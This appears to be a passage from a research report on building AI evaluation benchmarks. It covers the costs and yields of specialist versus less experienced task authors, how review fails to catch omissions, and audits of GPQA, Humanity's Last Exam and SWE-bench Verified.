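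The rubrics often gave the altered answer the same score as the original. In one case, an answer that recommended a hundred times the safe dose scored almost the same as the safe one. The rubrics worked best when a criterion covered the fact that was wrong, and worst on errors that nobody could have foreseen. A clinician can write a criterion for the correct dose of a drug the answer should mention, but not for every drug a model might bring up unprompted. More experienced authors would foresee more errors, but never all of them.

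### Exam questions by students and models

Medical schools can measure how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones with a discrimination index, which is higher when the people who answer the question correctly also tend to do well on the whole exam. Schools can then compare experienced and less experienced authors by results instead of opinions.

*Comparison of Psychometric Performance of Faculty and Student Authored Anatomy Exam Items* (Williams, Kaiser and Long, 2026) compared exam questions written by teachers and fourth-year medical students. On most of the eight exams, the two groups' questions worked about equally well. The students' questions were better at separating stronger from weaker candidates on one exam, and the teachers' were better on another. But each exam contained only 5 to 12 student questions, too few to detect a moderate difference. The teachers had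 also reviewed and edited the students' questions, so the result reflects students and teachers working together more than students alone.

*Inclusion of MCQs written by radiology residents in their annual evaluation* (Amini, Michoux and colleagues, 2020) compares questions written by residents, who are doctors in training, with questions written by their teachers. Editors checked only the spelling and format.

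| | Residents' questions | Teachers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 58 | 63 |
| Average share of correct answers | 81% | 64% |
| Wrong options that almost nobody chose, per question | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| Average discrimination index | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The residents' questions were easier and relied more on memory, which fits the idea that less experienced authors write about typical cases. But they were also better at separating stronger candidates from weaker ones, which Amini and colleagues suspect was partly artificial. Only residents in their third to fifth years wrote questions, while all five years took the exam, so the senior residents may have found their own group's questions especially easy. The residents who wrote questions also knew that these might appear in their own assessment and could have made them easy on purpose.

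The results for models are mixed. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, the average discrimination index was 0.19 for AI-written questions and 0.29 for human-written ones. On three of the AI-written questions, weaker students did better than stronger ones. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports that AI-written questions were easier than human-written ones but found no significant difference in discrimination.

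These exams mostly test established knowledge. The medical students had completed the full anatomy course, so they knew the subject despite being less experienced than their teachers. An author who has never seen a house sale collapse lacks comparable knowledge for writing a task about one.

The discrimination index also can't detect something that every author has left out, because it compares each question with the rest of the exam. Suppose 50 tax questions all test the residence rule and none tests whether a candidate would warn a client about a deadline. Candidates who know the rule will do well throughout, so every question will appear to discriminate well. To find the omission, someone would have to compare the exam scores with how the candidates later advised real clients.

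## What a usable task costs in money and in specialist hours

Less experienced authors charge less per hour than specialists, but each usable task they write can cost more once rejected tasks and specialists' reviews are counted. This matters because an evaluator might accept somewhat worse tasks if they were much cheaper.

### Prices and pay

The most detailed prices come from the market for training tasks. In early 2026, the people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A price of $20,000 was possible but rare, and was mentioned for especially complex software engineering. If all the money went on wages at $150 an hour, $200 would pay for 80 minutes of work and $2,000 for a little over 13 hours.

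Two founders of companies that build environments said independently that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, which let the supplier sell the same work to several laboratories. Evaluators will probably pay closer to the exclusive price, because a task is a poor test of a model that has trained on it. A task that sells for $500 on non-exclusive terms might cost an evaluator $2,000 to $2,500.

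More recent figures are hourly rates. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) found job listings at Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI labs, ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's website gave an average of $86. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story, reported advertised rates of up to $400 for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The two sets of figures cover different jobs, so they don't show that pay has more than doubled.

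Some work pays by the task. Mercor's listing *Civil Rights Attorney* offers a lawyer $1,750 to $2,150 to build a realistic set of working files, including case memos, pleadings and email threads. At $400 an hour, that is roughly four to five and a half hours' pay. The laboratory presumably pays more, since Mercor has to cover its own costs.

At the low-paid end of the market, Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor took people off a Meta data-labelling project with a base rate of $21 an hour and offered them very similar work at $16. Rates also vary widely within a field. In December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, counting only roles open to US residents. These figures come from advertisements and are not wages paid, but a gap that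 wide still makes hourly pay a poor guide to how much an author knows.

### A simple cost model

An evaluator can compare the options by dividing what it spends on each submitted task by the yield:

cost per usable task = (writing cost + review cost) / yield

The same formula works for specialist hours, which an evaluator should count separately because it may run out of specialists before it runs out of money:

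specialist hours per usable task = (specialist hours spent writing + specialist hours spent reviewing) / yield

The figures in this example are invented. A specialist who earns $150 an hour spends ten hours writing a task, another specialist reviews it for an hour, and 90% of such tasks are kept. A less experienced creator who earns $40 an hour also takes ten hours, but a specialist needs two hours to review the task, and only 40% are kept. The last column shows the results if that review takes six hours.

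| | Specialist writes | Less experienced creator, two-hour review | Less experienced creator, six-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $1,500 | $400 | $400 |
| Review | $150 | $300 | $900 |
| Yield | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| **Cost per usable task** | **about $1,830** | **$1,750** | **$3,250** |
| **Specialist hours per usable task** | **12.2** | **5** | **15** |

With a two-hour review, a usable task costs almost the same from a less experienced creator as from a specialist. The less experienced creator charges about a quarter as much per hour, but the evaluator has to pay for two and a half submissions to get one usable task. Using the less experienced creator does take less than half as much of the specialists' time. With a six-hour review, it costs more and takes more specialist time than having a specialist write the task.

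Between those cases, the option that costs less money takes more specialist time. Using a less experienced creator is cheaper only if a review takes less than about 2.2 hours, but it saves specialist time as long as a review takes less than about 4.9. If a review takes three or four hours, an evaluator with plenty of money and few specialists should use less experienced creators. One with a small budget and several willing specialists should ask the specialists to write the tasks. For a given pair of yields, the choice therefore depends mainly on how long a specialist takes to review a task compared with writing one.

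The disagreement shrinks as specialists' pay rises. At $400 an hour, the less experienced creator is cheaper if a review takes less than 3.9 hours, because the specialists' time now accounts for most of the cost of either option.

The same calculation applies to drafts written by AI. If the drafts cost almost nothing, and specialists still needed two hours to review each one and accepted 40%, a usable task would cost about $750 but take five specialist hours.

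### Review times and yields in practice

Evaluators seldom publish how long review takes. *LexPilot* (2026), which tests legal advice to lay people in Chinese civil cases, is an exception. For a preliminary study, 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, drafted 800 requests for advice. They worked about five hours each at $7 an hour. Two people with master's degrees in law then spent 15 hours each reviewing all 800, at $15 an hour. On average, a request took six minutes to write and a little over two minutes to review, counting both reviewers.

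The reviewers also spent seven hours each writing 72 requests themselves. That is about 6 minutes per request if each wrote a full set, or 12 if they shared the work. At that rate, they would have needed 78 to 156 hours to write all 800, so using students saved at least 48 hours of their time. However, the review only involved deciding whether each request was complete or left out information that mattered. Checking a reference answer and a rubric would take much longer.

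In *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in eight fields, 71 specialists reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 rubric criteria, or about 31 per task. At one minute per criterion, checking the rubric alone would take about half an hour per task. The reviewers also had to consider whether the task was realistic, whether the files were sufficient and whether anything revealed the answer.

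Tasks written by specialists may also need long reviews. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each GDPval task an average of five reviews. With five one-hour reviews by specialists, the specialist-written task in the example would cost $2,500 and take 16.7 specialist hours.

Yields are easier to find. *OfficeTown* kept 394 of the 1,051 candidates that its specialists reviewed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents use business software, kept 45% of its candidates, many of them after two or three rounds. For *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether written guidance helps agents with professional tasks, 142 people submitted 400 tasks and reviewers accepted 87. The next table applies these yields to the example, with the same $400 writing cost and two-hour review.

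| Source of the yield | Yield | Cost per usable task | Specialist hours per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillsBench* | 22% | $3,220 | 9.2 |
| *OfficeTown* | 37% | $1,870 | 5.3 |
| *SaaS-Bench* | 45% | $1,560 | 4.4 |

These benchmarks had different kinds of authors and different rules, and some of the tasks they dropped may have been sound, so the table shows only how much the result depends on yield. At the *SkillsBench* rate, the less experienced creator costs far more than the specialist but still needs fewer specialist hours.

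The 90% yield for specialists is probably too high. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of changes to large software projects, written by engineers who know the code. Thirty-nine engineers from the freelance network Toptal contributed, but the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them, partly because the team selected tasks that current models found hard. The team also recorded 13 rejections, including four for untested reference solutions and three for weak or broken graders. Even an excellent engineer can easily make these mistakes when building a task. If specialists' yield were also 45%, each usable task in the example would cost about $3,670 and take 24 specialist hours.

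Ten hours may also be too little for hard software tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) notes that FrontierCode, a benchmark built by software maintainers, took them over 40 hours of work per task. At $120 an hour, that is more than $4,800 per task.

An evaluator can spend less on failed tasks by rejecting them early. Vrdoljak and colleagues had reviewers approve a short draft, with the prompt and a grading plan, before the author built anything. Suppose a less experienced creator spends one of the ten hours on such a draft and a specialist spends half an hour reading it. If half of the drafts pass and 80% of the finished tasks survive a two-hour review, the overall yield is still 40%, but a usable task costs about $1,110 instead of $1,750 and takes 3.75 specialist hours instead of five.

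### Why specialists' time is hard to buy

Many specialists do this work alongside another job. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a San Francisco hospital paediatrician who spends ten hours a week on it. At the rates in the example, she could write about 43 usable tasks a year, or review enough submissions to yield 104.

Factors other than pay also limit specialists' time. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. To train and evaluate the chatbot, the team wanted examples of good advice from the university's teaching consultants.

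The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but gave up because recording would have needed consent and might have damaged lecturers' trust in the service. They staged four consultations instead, but these took too much work to clean up. They then built a program that played a lecturer and paid 18 specialists by the hour to type advice to it whenever they liked. This produced just over 130 dialogues, about seven per person. One specialist could manage only two or three at a time before the problems began to repeat. The developers decided the dialogues were too few for training, so they generated 1,000 artificial ones and, for lack of time, didn't check them directly.

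Writing the evaluation criteria was also hard. The team ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid specialists who revised the criteria a model would use to score the chatbot. Several had trouble remembering to judge the criteria and not the chatbot. One asked to see the criteria beforehand to have time to connect them with real work. Later, the specialists found scoring whole conversations too tedious, so the developers took over, reasoning that they had learned how the specialists would judge.

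Higher pay might have bought more hours, but it wouldn't have made the work less repetitive or better explained. Trust also mattered. The specialists were comfortable helping colleagues at their own university but said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. One worried about handing over "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. The study covered one small team at one university, and Mercor's tens of thousands of contractors show that many professionals will work for commercial laboratories. But the study suggests that a team may turn to less experienced people or synthetic data because its specialists are tired or busy, without ever deciding that these substitutes are good enough.

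### Costs outside the formula

Baselining, which means timing skilled people on a task to establish how hard it is, adds to the cost of every option. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional work, experts who had not helped write or review the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, a fifth of the total. They took an average of 1.37 hours per task, compared with an estimated 1.70. At $150 an hour, timing one person costs about $205 per task. Baselining also revealed minor problems in 10% of the tasks, so part of this expense replaces spending on other checks.

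Timing people on longer tasks costs more. METR spent over $150,000 on it, according to Kwa's reply to abstractapplic, which comes to at least $880 for each of the 170 tasks in its set. Some evaluations have no controlled human baseline, including *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents. The paper estimates that a baseline with one person per task, at three hours each and $15 an hour, would have cost $4,950 for 110 tasks. Specialists at $150 an hour would have cost ten times as much.

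The evaluator's accounts may not include the professional work that specialists give up. If a tax firm asks a salaried partner to write tasks, there is no invoice, but the firm loses the fees the partner would otherwise have earned. At a hypothetical rate of $600 an hour, 12.2 hours of writing and review cost the firm $7,320 in lost fees, compared with $3,000 for five hours of review. Patients and clients may also have to wait longer, which hourly rates don't account for.

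Management may be the largest of these costs. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", and that managing them and controlling quality is the difficult part. A researcher added that someone has to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't just using language models to do the work. The time this takes depends on the number of authors as well as the number of tasks. Suppose training and supervising each author takes five specialist hours. With 39 authors for 100 tasks, as in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, that adds about two hours per usable task. With 142 authors for 87 tasks, as in *SkillsBench*, it adds about eight. If we add two hours per task for specialists and eight for less experienced creators to the original example, the less experienced creators' advantage falls from about seven specialist hours per task to about one. Keeping good authors for many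 tasks would restore most of that advantage.

Tasks also become less useful as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a laboratory might drop a training task once a model passes it about 70% of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the task suite METR expanded in January as already nearly saturated. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that by early October four leading models were within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE, another set of original software tasks, so their scores barely distinguished them. An $1,830 task that stays useful for a year costs about $150 a month, while a $1,750 task that lasts six months costs about $290. There is little evidence about whose tasks last longer, but specialists have an advantage if they can write harder ones.

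Finally, the formula counts a task as usable once reviewers accept it, but they accept some faulty ones. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe two audits by OpenAI of benchmarks drawn from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, although people had screened the benchmark. In July it estimated that about 30% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark. If 30% of accepted tasks are broken, a price of $1,750 per accepted task works out to $2,500 per sound one.

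Wrong decisions can cost even more. The company that stood to lose $10 million by misjudging a model on its 100 tasks faces an additional expected loss of $1,000 per task for each percentage point increase in the risk of that mistake. Using less experienced creators saved only about $80 per task in the example.

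## Whether review can restore what the author missed

Having less experienced creators or models write tasks saves specialists' time only if reviewers can find the mistakes, and some mistakes are much easier to find than others. Suppose whoever wrote Anna's home-sale task said in the reference answer that a January 2027 sale would fail the residence test, forgot to include the date she moved out, or left the answer in a folder the model can open. A careful reviewer could find any of these by comparing the parts of the task with each other or with the IRS guide. They are *visible errors*, because the task itself contains evidence that something is wrong.

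The five-line version omits the August 2027 deadline, but its prompt, files, reference answer and rubric are all consistent with each other and with the tax code. A reviewer will notice the omission only if they already know that the deadline matters.

### METR's quality assurance run

METR's *Quality Assurance* describes how someone other than the author should test a task for METR's bounty programme. The tester can't know anything about the solution beyond what the prompt reveals. They should be fairly skilled in the field, which for a software task means at least a few years of programming experience. They have the same files, software and instructions as an AI agent would, and the same restrictions, such as no internet access.

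Testers time themselves and log their progress at regular intervals, such as every half hour. The logs help METR judge how hard the task is and whether the scoring makes sense. Programmers also save their work at each stage, so METR can later start an AI agent partway through. Testers may use AI tools if they record which ones and make sure nobody trains a model on the task. Afterwards they answer review questions.

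METR allows two shortcuts in testing tasks. If someone has already done the task, for example as homework, the author can document how long it took and then check only the technical setup. That check involves submitting a wrong solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, and confirming that each gets the expected score. If a task is too long to test in full, the tester reads the instructions, explores the files, describes a plan and may get hints or partial solutions to save time.

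A trial like this is good for finding missing files and loopholes, but it would probably not find the missing deadline. A tester who attempted the five-line version of Anna's task would work out that both dates qualify, score five out of five and report that everything worked. An experienced tax adviser might add a warning about August 2027, but the score would be the same, so someone would have to read the answer and ask why the rubric didn't cover the warning. Submitting good and bad solutions has a similar weakness, because the author chooses them. An author who doesn't know about the deadline won't think to submit an answer that omits it as a bad example.

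### GPQA

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were studying for them. Two other experts in the same field answered each question, and the author could revise it after the first expert's comments. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted web access, and spent more than half an hour on average. Authors earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the outsiders did not. The experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, when guessing would give 25%.

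The experts' success was evidence that a question was clear and its answer correct, and the outsiders' failure was evidence that it required expertise. Neither was enough alone, since outsiders also fail questions with wrong answers. But the experts answered 65% of questions correctly, which leaves some doubt about the other third. Some of those misses were clear mistakes by the experts, and excluding them raises the figure to 74%.

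This design also finds mainly visible errors. An expert who thinks a multiple-choice question misses the point still has to pick one of the options, so the score doesn't record the objection. Experts' answers also can't reveal that the whole set of questions leaves out something scientists need to know.

GPQA is now mostly of historical interest because the best models score too close to perfect for it to show much difference between them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the organisers of a newer test, Humanity's Last Exam, cites GPQA as an example of how quickly models reach near-perfect scores on a new benchmark.

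### Humanity's Last Exam

To keep *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) difficult for models, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) accepted only questions that models failed. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, organised HLE. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 public questions. Each came with a short answer and a written solution.

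Before submitting a question, the author had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two other OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer passed if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees reduced these to 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and experts chose the final set.

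The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could co-author the paper. These rewards attracted experts but also gave question writers a reason to keep trying until the models failed. The models could be marked wrong as easily because the writer's answer was incorrect as because the question was hard.

Reviewers were poorly placed to tell the difference. According to Phan and colleagues, the instructions allowed about three to five minutes per question and did not require reviewers to verify the whole solution. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Most biologists couldn't check that in five minutes. The organisers had a practical reason for the limit, since reviewing 13,000 questions once, at five minutes each, takes almost 1,100 hours, and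 an hour on each would have taken 13,000.

Before release, the organisers had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. The organisers then removed or revised questions with problems like those the students found, including some by authors whose submissions had low acceptance rates. A second sample of 200 gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%, or about 385 of the 2,500 questions.

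In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published a less favourable result. It used its own literature-searching agent and independent experts to check 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research supported about half of the official answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. Published research contradicted about 29%, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

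The organisers replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that this would rise to 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. The organisers also note that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily verify, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

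The objection to relying on one reviewer is fair, but it also applies to the original process. If confirming an answer can require several experts and an obscure paper, a reviewer with five minutes had little chance of confirming it. A disagreement rate of 18% is also high for a test meant to measure the limits of expert knowledge.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts made the final decision. Two expert teams then independently proposed repairs for the faulty questions.

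| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

These figures do not mean that 73% of the original answers were wrong. Ten of the 19 kinds of defect the researchers recorded concern the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The researchers also put questions in the uncertain group if they lacked the expertise to verify them.

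The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many questions were seriously flawed. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, then

share of seriously flawed questions ≈ overall gain / gain on flawed questions

The midpoints give 8.5/35, or about 24%, between the organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. This is only a rough estimate, because those two figures cover fewer subjects. Models also helped identify the faults and suggest repairs, which may have moved some answers closer to those that models tend to produce.

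Zhai and colleagues allowed only repairs that kept what a question was meant to test. This is a sensible rule for correcting a published benchmark, but it prevents reviewers from adding what the author left out. Under the same rule, a reviewer of Anna's task could correct a wrong date but not add the deadline, because adding it would turn a test of the residence rule into a test of advice.

HLE's organisers paid for questions that models failed, then gave reviewers too little time to find out why the models had failed. This probably contributed more to HLE's errors than a lack of academic knowledge did, although the authors did make the mistakes and some submitted poor questions more often than others.

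### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether models can repair software. Its creators took the tasks from the public records of 12 Python software projects instead of offering prizes for them, and at first nobody checked each task. A model receives the project's code and a user's description of a problem, and has to fix the problem. The grader then runs tests, hidden from the model, that the project's programmers wrote to check their own fix.

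In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released a screened version of the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers passed a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled, then reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers independently judged whether each task's description was clear enough and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of the three reported a serious problem.

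Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other problems ruled out 68.3% of the tasks. One test required the exact wording of a warning, which programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI put 500 of the remaining tasks into SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4o's best score was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

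But many faulty tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test called a new function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for things the description hadn't asked for. One of these came from a change that fixed three problems, and its tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

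In this second example, the description left out two problems, and a reviewer could discover the omission because the tests still referred to them. If someone had also removed those tests, the task would have been consistent and fair but easier, and a reviewer couldn't have told from the task that anything was missing.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best reported score in February was 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", after previously estimating an error rate of 5–10%.

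A model could exceed that limit if it had memorized the original fixes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce a fix or specific details for some of the tasks, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's later release notes. A high score on tasks like this may show only that the answer was in the model's training data.

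The programmers who wrote the tests knew their projects very well, but they were checking their own fixes and had no reason to allow for other people's. They didn't know what the evaluation was for, which is one of the three kinds of knowledge. The original faults came mainly from using the tests for a purpose the programmers hadn't intended. The reviewers were professional developers but not necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed. They missed some faults, including the unexplained function name, that they could have found by comparing the description with the tests.

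### Why the quality of submissions matters

Reviewers can be good at finding faults and still leave a benchmark with many faulty tasks. Suppose that they pass 95% of sound tasks and 20% of unsound ones. If a share *s* of the submissions are sound, then

unsound share of accepted tasks = 0.2(1 − *s*) / (0.95*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*))

The table shows what happens to 1,000 submissions from a strong pool of authors and a weak one.

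| | 90% of submissions sound | 40% of submissions sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks accepted | 855 | 380 |
| Unsound tasks accepted | 20 | 120 |
| Total accepted | 875 | 500 |
| **Unsound share of accepted tasks** | **2%** | **24%** |

The same reviewers produce a benchmark with about ten times the error rate when reviewing the weaker pool. To make the two benchmarks equally reliable, they would have to pass only 1.5% of the weaker pool's unsound tasks instead of 20%. So if specialists' submissions are sounder, an evaluator who uses less experienced authors needs much better reviewers than one who uses specialists.

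SWE-bench seems to be a real example. For every 1,000 tasks, the 2024 reviewers removed 683 and kept 317. If we apply the 16% fault rate from the later audit, about 52 of the tasks they kept were faulty. If everything they removed was also faulty, they caught 683 of 735 faulty tasks, or 93%, yet about one in six of the tasks they kept was still faulty. The share they caught was probably lower, because OpenAI thinks the screening also removed some good tasks.

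### Selecting tasks that models fail

Evaluators often discard tasks that current models pass, because those tasks can't show whether the next model is better. But models also fail tasks that have wrong reference answers or unfair tests, so discarding the ones they pass leaves a higher share of faulty tasks in the set.

Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 submissions are sound. A model passes 80% of the sound tasks but only 5% of the unsound ones, because it seldom gives the same wrong answer as the author. The evaluator keeps the tasks that the model fails and sends them to the same reviewers. The last row shows the results for a better model, which passes 98% of the sound tasks.

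| Filter | Sound tasks sent to reviewers | Unsound tasks sent to reviewers | Unsound share after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 2% |
| Model passes 80% of sound tasks | 180 | 95 | 10% |
| Model passes 98% of sound tasks | 18 | 95 | 53% |

The authors and reviewers are equally good in all three cases. The error rate rises because the filter removes most of the sound tasks and almost none of the unsound ones. The rate also rises as models improve, which is when evaluators most want harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified had a similar pattern, with serious faults in 59% of the tasks o3 struggled with but perhaps 16% of the whole set.

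The filter does help with faults that make a task too easy. If a model can pass by exploiting a loophole, it probably will, and the evaluator will discard the task. The filter would also reject the five-line version of Anna's task, because Astra and Opus both get the dates right. From that rejection, the author would learn that the task needed to be harder, but not that the deadline was missing. An author who didn't know about the deadline might add an obscure tax rule instead, or remove information from the prompt until the models failed.

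Authors can also make the problem worse by responding to the filter. In the example, they write all their tasks first and the model only selects among them, but people writing questions for HLE could test a question, change it and try again, and were offered money and co-authorship if the models failed. An author who accidentally made a question ambiguous would have seen the models start to fail, and might have taken this as a sign of success. GPQA's bonuses gave authors a reason to avoid ambiguity, since they earned more when other experts could answer the question.

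### Adding more reviewers

An evaluator with a weak pool of authors could ask several people to review each task. If three reviewers with the same accuracy as before work independently, and all of them have to approve a task, they accept 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the unsound tasks and reject about 14% of the sound ones. In the pool where 40% of submissions are sound, this reduces the unsound share of accepted tasks from 24% to about 1%.

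That calculation assumes each reviewer has a new chance of noticing the fault. If none of them knows about the August 2027 deadline, the third is no more likely to notice its absence than the first. Suppose 100 of the 600 unsound tasks contain omissions like this, and reviewers pass them as often as sound tasks because nothing looks wrong.

| | Submitted | After one review | After three reviews |
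|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 400 | 380 | 343 |
| With visible errors | 500 | 100 | 4 |
| With omissions | 100 | 95 | 86 |
| **Unsound share** | **60%** | **34%** | **21%** |

Three reviews remove almost all the visible errors, but the omissions remain. More reviewers of the same kind could not bring the unsound share below 20%, because they would reject sound tasks and tasks with omissions at the same rate.

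One reviewer with the missing knowledge could do much more. If a specialist then reviewed the remaining tasks and caught 80% of the omissions, the unsound share would fall to about 5%. The 80% may be optimistic. When Szymanski and colleagues showed dietitians models' answers, the dietitians noticed faults they hadn't listed before, but a neat rubric may give a reviewer less to react to than a bad answer. The HLE and SWE-bench audits don't help to estimate the share of omissions a specialist would catch, because the auditors checked whether answers and tests were correct, not whether the questions left out something important.

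A specialist who finds an omission also has to repair it. In Anna's case, this takes one extra line in the rubric and a sentence in the reference answer, because her records already contain the date she moved out. Other omissions take much longer to repair. If a task should have tested whether a model notices that two documents conflict, and the author supplied only one, the specialist has to write the second document, decide what a good adviser would do about the conflict, and change the answer and rubric to match. The specialist then ends up doing much of the work that the evaluator was trying to save.

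## Practices that raise volume and keep the distinctions

Specialists can prevent many omissions instead of repairing them. Before the author starts, a specialist can explain the August 2027 deadline in a few minutes, and the same explanation can serve every later home-sale task. Most of the practices below therefore involve specialists early.

### Specifications and grading guidance

A specialist can list the downstream failure modes and specify a task around them, and someone else can build it. For home sales, a tax adviser might list two: a client who waits for a better price can miss the deadline for the full exclusion, and an adviser who takes the move-out date from the wrong document can get the deadline wrong. To cover the missed deadline, the specialist specifies that Anna's records must contain a date she doesn't mention in her question, and that the rubric must require a warning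 about the deadline at the end of August 2027. Covering the wrong date requires two documents that disagree, such as a final electricity bill from June 2024 and a removal firm's invoice from August. A less experienced creator can then write the records, the prompt and the rest of the rubric.

In METR's bounty programme, outside authors wrote the specifications and METR commented on them within a few days. METR advised authors to ask for comments at least once per task, before spending much time building it. METR's checklist covers the hard steps in a task but not the problems that can arise after delivery, so a specialist would have to add those.

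Vague words can make an otherwise good specification ambiguous. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a survey of 70 British medical examiners in which 51 took "always" to mean 100% of the time and three took it to mean 80%. An instruction to "mention timing issues" leaves even more room for interpretation. A better instruction would require the answer to give the month when Anna's eligibility ends.

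Specialists can also write the grading guidance. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe in *Long-Form Tasks* how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, does this for questions about laboratory work. One task is to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. Experts define what an answer needs for each score from 0 to 10. To get a given score, an answer must also meet the requirements for every lower score. An answer that scores below 5 lacks something essential, so the experiment would fail.

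This scale stops an answer from making up for a fatal omission with a lot of minor detail, but answers of different quality can still tie. Two answers that leave out the same critical step might both score 2, even if adding that step would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. The institute therefore also assigns each requirement one to four points and reports each answer's share of the points alongside its main score.

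A model grades the answers. When experts rechecked a small sample of petunia answers that the model had scored 5 or higher, they downgraded more than 70%. A common fault was failing to name a specific vector, the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The experts' guidance required one, but the model tended to grade this leniently. Pencharz and colleagues suggest dropping such a requirement if the experts decide it doesn't matter, and otherwise stating explicitly that a generic vector is wrong. Current models would probably follow the guidance more closely than the 2024 models the institute used.

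The grader agreed with experts only after several rounds of revision, and little of that work carried over to new tasks. The experts also had to list every valid method, because the grader marked down answers that used an unlisted one. Guidance this detailed takes a lot of work to write for a single task and makes more sense when many tasks can share it.

### Pairs of answers that must not tie

An evaluator can test a grader before any model attempts the task. A specialist supplies two answers, one clearly better than the other, and the evaluator rejects the task if the grader doesn't score the better one higher. In Anna's case, the specialist could write a good answer, then copy it without the sentence about August 2027 to make the worse one. Both score five out of five on the five-line rubric, so the evaluator returns the task to its author.

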